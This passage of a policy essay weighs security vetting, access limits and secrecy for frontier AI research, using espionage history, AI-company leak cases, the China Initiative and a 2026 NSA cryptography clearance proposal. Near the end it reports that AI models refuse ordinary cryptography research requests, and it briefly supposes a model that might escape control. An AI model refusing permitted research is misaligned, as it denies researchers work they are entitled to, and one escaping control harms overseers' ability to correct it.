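Financial checks might have flagged some of the 209 spies in Herbig's data. About a third had trouble with debt before they began spying, and about a fifth showed unexplained wealth while they were doing it. The true shares may be higher because public sources are incomplete. But many recent spies received nothing, either because the FBI caught them first or because they acted out of conviction. A database search would find little on someone like Hall, who took no money and told almost nobody.

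The system also depends partly on honest reporting. Benjamin Bishop, a defence contractor with a Top Secret clearance, began a relationship with a Chinese graduate student in 2011 and gave her classified information. He was supposed to declare such contacts, but disguised her identity on the form. Automated searches also have difficulty detecting an unreported conversation at a conference, a bank account in a country that doesn't share records, or a threat to a researcher's parents.

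Monitoring at work can fill some of these gaps. A company can see that an engineer is opening files unrelated to her job, which no credit agency could tell it. But an engineer who is curious or has changed projects can look much like one preparing to steal, so this monitoring also has a base-rate problem.

### Recent thefts and leaks

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he had moved more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the systems that make thousands of chips work together. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another. The jury accepted that he had meant to benefit the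 Chinese government.

The nationality rule for clearances would have kept Ding, a Chinese citizen, out of a classified programme. A check on his past conduct would probably have found nothing when Google hired him in 2019, three years before he began copying files. Repeated checks might have revealed his travel or his Chinese business interests. Google discovered the theft in December 2023, more than a year and a half after it began. Closer monitoring of the files could have stopped him much earlier.

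Other recent cases at AI companies would also have been hard to prevent with a clearance check. In August 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued a former engineer whom it accused of copying confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. If the accusation is true, he copied them in his last days at the company, and an investigator would not have found a rival's job offer when he was hired. Limits on what departing staff can copy would have been more useful.

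OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers, which he considered normal practice. Vetting probably would not have predicted a disagreement about what counted as confidential, but clear rules might have prevented it.

Vetting was irrelevant in another OpenAI case because the hacker was an outsider who did not need an employee's help. The New York Times reported in 2024 that the hacker had broken into the company's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions.

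These are only the cases that became public, and companies have reasons to keep others secret. The sample is therefore biased in the same way as the data on government spies.

Government clearances don't reliably prevent leaks either. Jack Teixeira, a young technician in the Air National Guard, posted classified documents in an online chat group until his arrest in April 2023. Officials had cleared him despite a school suspension over remarks about weapons. Some of his colleagues later saw him looking at intelligence he didn't need for his job, but they did not fully report it. A stricter adjudicator might have refused him, but refusing everyone with a similar school record would also exclude many harmless people. Limiting his access to what he needed for his job would have been more targeted.

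### Vetting compared with limits on access

Vetting reduces the chance that any one employee is a spy, while access limits reduce the number of employees who could do serious harm. To compare them, suppose one person in 1,000 is a spy, as in the polygraph example, and strict vetting removes 80% of spies. The table gives the chance that at least one person able to copy the model weights is a spy.

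| People who can copy the weights | Without strict vetting | With strict vetting |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 55% | 15% |
| 40 | 4% | 0.8% |

Cutting the group from 800 people to 40 does more to stop spies and leaks than strictly vetting all 800. It also harms fewer innocent people. If vetting wrongly flagged 16% of loyal staff, it would flag about 128 people in the larger group and about six in the smaller one.

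The calculation overstates the benefit of limiting access, though, because a foreign service would concentrate on the 40 people who had it. If each had a 1% chance of being a spy, as assumed earlier for a company's 40 custodians, vetting that removed 80% of spies would cut the chance of at least one spy among them from 33% to about 8%. Strict vetting is therefore best used on a small group, where experienced investigators can spend a lot of time on each person.

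In a survey by Gekker and colleagues, experts ranked hardware that protects weights and other AI components during use as the fourth most important project, and a tamper-resistant module for storing weights as the eighth. Nevo wants both screening and technical controls, and also proposes that government teams regularly attack AI systems using an employee's login to test whether a rogue insider could succeed.

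Access limits can fail too, often because organisations don't apply them. After Edward Snowden leaked National Security Agency documents in 2013, the agency's director announced plans to cut its roughly 1,000 system administrators by about 90%. Three years later the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with special access. That same month the FBI arrested Harold Martin, a contractor who, according to Jaros and colleagues, was accused of taking 50 terabytes of government data over two decades. An AI company under pressure to release its next model could easily let its list of authorised people grow.

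Limits on copying also do little to protect research methods, which staff can remember. Jaros and colleagues knew how 45 of the 83 people they studied had removed material, and ten of those had memorised it. Fuchs needed to understand implosion to do his job, so even strict need-to-know rules would have left him with one of the most valuable secrets at Los Alamos.

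## What vetting and secrecy cost the research

Stricter need-to-know rules at Los Alamos would also have slowed scientists who never spied. Secrecy and vetting can hold back research in other ways, by removing people who already work on a project, discouraging others from joining and making it risky to object.

### Compartmentation and the open colloquium

Compartmentation in American atomic research began before the army took charge. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the government's uranium committee had to follow strict compartmentation from June 1940. General Groves later made it the centre of his security system, with the rule that people should know everything they needed for their own jobs and nothing else.

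Groves's second reason for the rule, according to Atomic Archive, was that he wanted scientists to spend all their time on the bomb and not pursue other interesting questions. Goldberg (1995) adds in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves saw their work as crucial but only one of many critical parts of the project. At Oak Ridge, an operator could watch a dial all day without knowing what the plant made.

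Withholding information from staff could be dangerous. Richard Feynman later recalled that staff at Oak Ridge were storing enriched uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, noticed the problem. Oppenheimer then sent Feynman to explain the physics, and the plant's engineers changed their designs.

Compartmentation may also have slowed the research. Leo Szilard said after the war that it had delayed the bomb by about 18 months, because people in separate groups held facts that nobody put together. Nobody can test that estimate, and Szilard was one of Groves's fiercest critics.

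Los Alamos was created partly to solve this problem. In 1942 the physicists working on the bomb's design were scattered across several universities and could not easily compare results. Oppenheimer argued for a single isolated laboratory where they could talk freely. Once it opened, he held a weekly colloquium, which Groves and other officers at first opposed. In an interview in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Innovation Through Teamwork*, Ben Diven, a physicist at Los Alamos, remembered that Oppenheimer insisted on letting people discuss everything. Hundreds of scientific staff could attend the colloquium, but many of the site's other workers could not.

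Thorpe and Shapin (2000), in *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?*, found that scientists and officers never fully agreed on what kind of place Los Alamos was, so they kept renegotiating who could talk to whom. Many physicists credited the laboratory's success to Oppenheimer and his open style, but other participants thought his role was smaller. These accounts come from people who enjoyed the freedom, and no closed laboratory did the same work for comparison. Openness probably helped in the summer of 1944, when tests showed that the planned plutonium bomb would not work and Oppenheimer reorganised much of the laboratory around implosion within weeks.

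The effect of free discussion on security is also uncertain, though it gave Fuchs a chance to hear about work beyond his own. The army relied mostly on controls around the site, including a fence, censored mail and limits on travel. AI researchers in San Francisco probably wouldn't accept those controls in exchange for free discussion at work.

An AI programme with 800 researchers has 319,600 pairs who could discuss their work (800 × 799 ÷ 2). If managers compartmentalise them into ten closed groups of 80, only 31,600 pairs can still do so, a cut of 90%. Most of the lost pairs would have had little to say to each other, but managers can't tell in advance which conversations would have prevented a month of failed training runs.

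### The Oppenheimer hearing

In 1943 the army put its need for Oppenheimer ahead of its doubts about him. Even Boris Pash, the counterintelligence officer who suspected Oppenheimer might still have links to the Communist Party, did not recommend dismissing him. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, Pash preferred to warn him about the espionage laws and assign him two bodyguards who would also watch him. The Atomic Energy Commission reviewed Oppenheimer's file in 1947 and let him keep his clearance.

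The case reopened in November 1953, when William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secrets, and the Commission suspended his clearance. A three-man board heard the case over about four weeks in April and May 1954. It found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb, which in 1949 he had advised against building. On 29 June the Commission voted four to one against him, citing his character and associations.

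The government revoked Oppenheimer's clearance the day before his consulting contract was due to expire. It could have ended his access by not renewing the contract. Revoking the clearance also signalled to other advisers that unwelcome advice could count against them. Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos signed a protest, and many physicists shunned Edward Teller, who had testified against Oppenheimer.

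The hearing is much weaker evidence that vetting slows research. Oppenheimer had not run a weapons laboratory since 1945, and the United States had already tested hydrogen bombs. He also kept his main job as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The case may have done the most harm by leading scientists to turn down government work or keep their doubts to themselves, but nobody knows how many did.

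### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen came to the United States from China in 1935 and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. He held a clearance during the war, and in 1945 the army sent him to Germany to question rocket engineers, including Wernher von Braun. In June 1950 the FBI asked him about meetings he had attended in the 1930s, which it believed were communist. He denied having been a member of the Communist Party, but the army withdrew his clearance.

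Qian could no longer do much of his research, so he decided to go back to China. Customs officers seized his papers, and immigration officials held him for two weeks. The government then ordered his deportation but kept him in the country for five years, hoping his knowledge would go out of date. It let him go in 1955, during talks with China over American prisoners. He soon took charge of China's new missile research institute, and China tested a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966.

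Dan Kimball, a senior navy official who had tried to stop Qian leaving, later called his treatment the stupidest thing the United States had ever done. The case shows that people refused a clearance keep what they know, and that a rival may offer them a better job. But China might still have had missiles without Qian, since the Soviet Union supplied rockets, designs and specialists until 1960 and China had other engineers. He might also have gone home anyway, because he had elderly family there. People remember his case because of how it ended, while researchers who lost a clearance and quietly took a civilian job are largely forgotten.

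### The China Initiative

The Department of Justice started the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. The department said about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions involved conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. The initiative's successes included the 2021 conviction of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal aircraft engine technology.

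Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) report in *Caught in the Crossfire* that, under the China Initiative, US officials openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and brought criminal charges against two dozen, most often for failing to disclose Chinese ties on grant applications. Officials arrested Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped all charges a year later. By then his research group had dispersed. The US Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. It said its review had found no evidence of racial bias, but accepted that the initiative had created a harmful perception of bias.

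Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Do not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worry about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Have thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Want to avoid federal grants (of those who have had one) | 45% |
| Are afraid to conduct research | 42% |
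| Want to contribute to American leadership in science | 89% |

These figures are probably too high. The survey was done for an advocacy group founded in response to Chen's case, and it used volunteers rather than a random sample. Xie and colleagues warn that how respondents were selected and their wish to give expected answers could both exaggerate the harm. The Initiative also wasn't the only cause of fear. Of the respondents who felt unsafe, 67% blamed government investigations and 65% blamed anti-Asian hate and violence.

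Far fewer scientists left than considered leaving. Xie and colleagues tracked scientists' moves through the addresses on their papers and found that the number returning to China had been rising for years before 2018. By 2018 it was three to five times its 2005–2010 level, and by 2021 it was five to six times that level in most fields. A later version of the study counted about 900 scientists of Chinese descent leaving the United States for any country in 2010 and about 2,600 in 2021. The number of such scientists in the United States also grew over that period, so the share who left rose less steeply than the number who left.

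Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate the effect of political tension by comparing ethnically Chinese students and scientists with others. They found that between 2016 and 2019 ethnically Chinese students became 16% less likely to start a doctorate in the United States, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the country also fell by 2% to 6%. This is better evidence than a survey of how scientists feel, but the period began before the Initiative, so the Initiative can't explain all of the change.

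Leading AI researchers seem to have stayed in the United States. Among those with Chinese first degrees in the Carnegie Endowment's group, only about 2% a year left American institutions. If such people make up 38% of the country's leading researchers and their departure rate doubled, the additional loss would be less than 1% of leading researchers a year. A national programme could lose many more if people stayed in the country but refused to join. If 45% of the same group avoided the programme, matching the share of respondents who said they avoided federal grants, it would lose access to about 17% of leading researchers. Some of these researchers could not hold a clearance anyway, but the programme would want them for its unclassified work.

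Vetting forms could be part of what deters applicants. Of the 445 respondents who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal trouble over mistakes in forms and disclosures. Standard Form 86 asks for far more detail about foreign contacts than a grant application does. A programme could reduce this fear cheaply by helping applicants with the form and letting them correct honest mistakes without penalty.

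### Clearances for AI cryptography research

In December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) was weighing a rule that would require people in the AI industry to hold security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, according to a Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The agency was also considering limits on what commercial users could do and a right to see important code-breaking results first. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November.

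The security case is serious because AI models had found weaknesses in encryption that people still use. Anyone who learned how to exploit them before they were fixed could read private messages or forge digital signatures. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites an Axios report that technology companies had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that bitcoin lost more than 20% of its value when the NSA and technology companies announced that some widely used encryption was weaker than they had thought. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to withhold their methods, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work.

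Researchers doubt that the restrictions would keep the knowledge from other countries. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," the security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters. One source said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, a Chinese company that kept working could have made up about two-thirds of the gap. The 90-day estimate is for AI models in general, though, and a Chinese company might be further behind in cryptography, or already ahead.

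The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones. An agency that sees every new weakness first might keep some of them for its own use. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) recalls the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption device that would have let the government read users' messages. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the government eventually dropped the plan. If studying such systems required a clearance, fewer independent experts could find their flaws.

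Foreign researchers would lose the most. One of Reuters' sources said some could be barred from reading their own work once it was classified. Americans without a clearance would also have to stop work while they waited for one, probably for months.

In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, the cryptographer Paul Grubbs (2026), who opposes the rules, worries particularly about universities. He predicts that some American cryptographers would move to Europe and others would do secret work at AI companies. He also reports that AI models have begun to refuse colleagues' ordinary research requests. Anthropic now forbids customers to use its models to find new ways of breaking widely used cryptography, and accepts that its safeguards may block some legitimate mathematics. It expects the safeguards to affect fewer than 6 in every 100,000 sessions with its Opus models, but those sessions could still involve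 a large share of the world's academic cryptographers.

The ban also applies to customers Anthropic has already vetted for security work. For them, a clearance might restore some access instead of removing it.

The clearance rule was still a proposal on 8 December. Wheatley writes that the NSA "intends" to require clearances, but Reuters reported only that the agency was weighing them, and could not establish whether they would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The NSA said that day that it was not slowing down technology, according to The Straits Times. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause. A binding rule for privately funded research would probably need a new law, and researchers could challenge it in court as a limit on free speech.

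A clearance rule looks too blunt for this problem because it would exclude many of the people best able to repair the weaknesses and would do nothing about researchers abroad. Companies could instead share each dangerous result only with a small group of defenders, including foreign experts, until engineers had fixed the affected systems. The government would also need someone outside the NSA to decide when to publish.

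### Dissent when access can be withdrawn

Suppose a researcher in a classified AI programme thinks her managers are ignoring a failed safety test. Telling an outsider about the test could be a crime. If she worked on unclassified research at a company, she could resign and describe her general concerns in public, within the limits of her contract.

She would also need her clearance to do her job. A manager who wanted to silence her could report a doubt about her conduct to the security office, which might suspend her access while it investigated. A contractor that couldn't use her on the project might then lay her off, even if she later won her case. Courts would be reluctant to help because of the *Egan* decision. If most frontier research had moved inside the programme, she might have nowhere else to continue her career.

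Private employers can also pressure staff. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public.

Federal law gives cleared whistleblowers some protection. A 2012 presidential directive forbids agencies to revoke a clearance in retaliation for a report made through approved channels, such as an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee. Congress passed a similar ban in 2014. Whistleblowers who believe officials have retaliated can appeal within the agency and then ask a panel of three inspectors general to review the case. Contractors' staff rely on several overlapping laws, and their protection can depend on which agency they work for. None of these rules protects someone who gives classified information to a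 newspaper.

Existing whistleblower laws may not cover AI safety concerns. They mainly protect reports of illegal acts, waste, abuse of authority and "substantial and specific" dangers to public health or safety. A researcher who thinks a new model has a 5% chance of escaping control might struggle to show that the danger is specific. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. She also proposes a dissent channel that would have to resolve each complaint, where a representative could speak for researchers and keep them anonymous.

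Those changes would help, but anonymity is difficult in a small team where only three people saw the test. Letting staff appeal to someone outside the programme, and continuing to pay them while officials review their access, would also help. Some complaints would be mistaken, and a few people might use them to delay a justified suspension. Those drawbacks seem acceptable because outside critics could not see the programme's work.

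### Travel limits in China

China has reportedly restricted its AI researchers' movements. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that the travellers might reveal secrets, or that the United States might detain them as bargaining chips. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and their meetings afterwards. The Information reported in March 2025 that some employees of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had been told to hand in their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and China has published no general rule, so it is unclear how many people the limits affect.

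American clearance holders also have to report personal trips abroad, and their agencies can refuse permission. The main difference is that an American can normally resign and leave the country, while a researcher without a passport can't take a job in California, whatever the salary.

Travel limits can therefore keep experts in the country, which vetting can't. They also make it harder for a foreign service to approach a researcher at a conference. But researchers miss conversations with colleagues abroad, and Chinese students overseas have a reason to hesitate before returning home. No public study has measured either of these harms. A democracy would find it very hard to impose such limits on civilians in peacetime, and an American programme that tried would probably lose many recruits before they signed.
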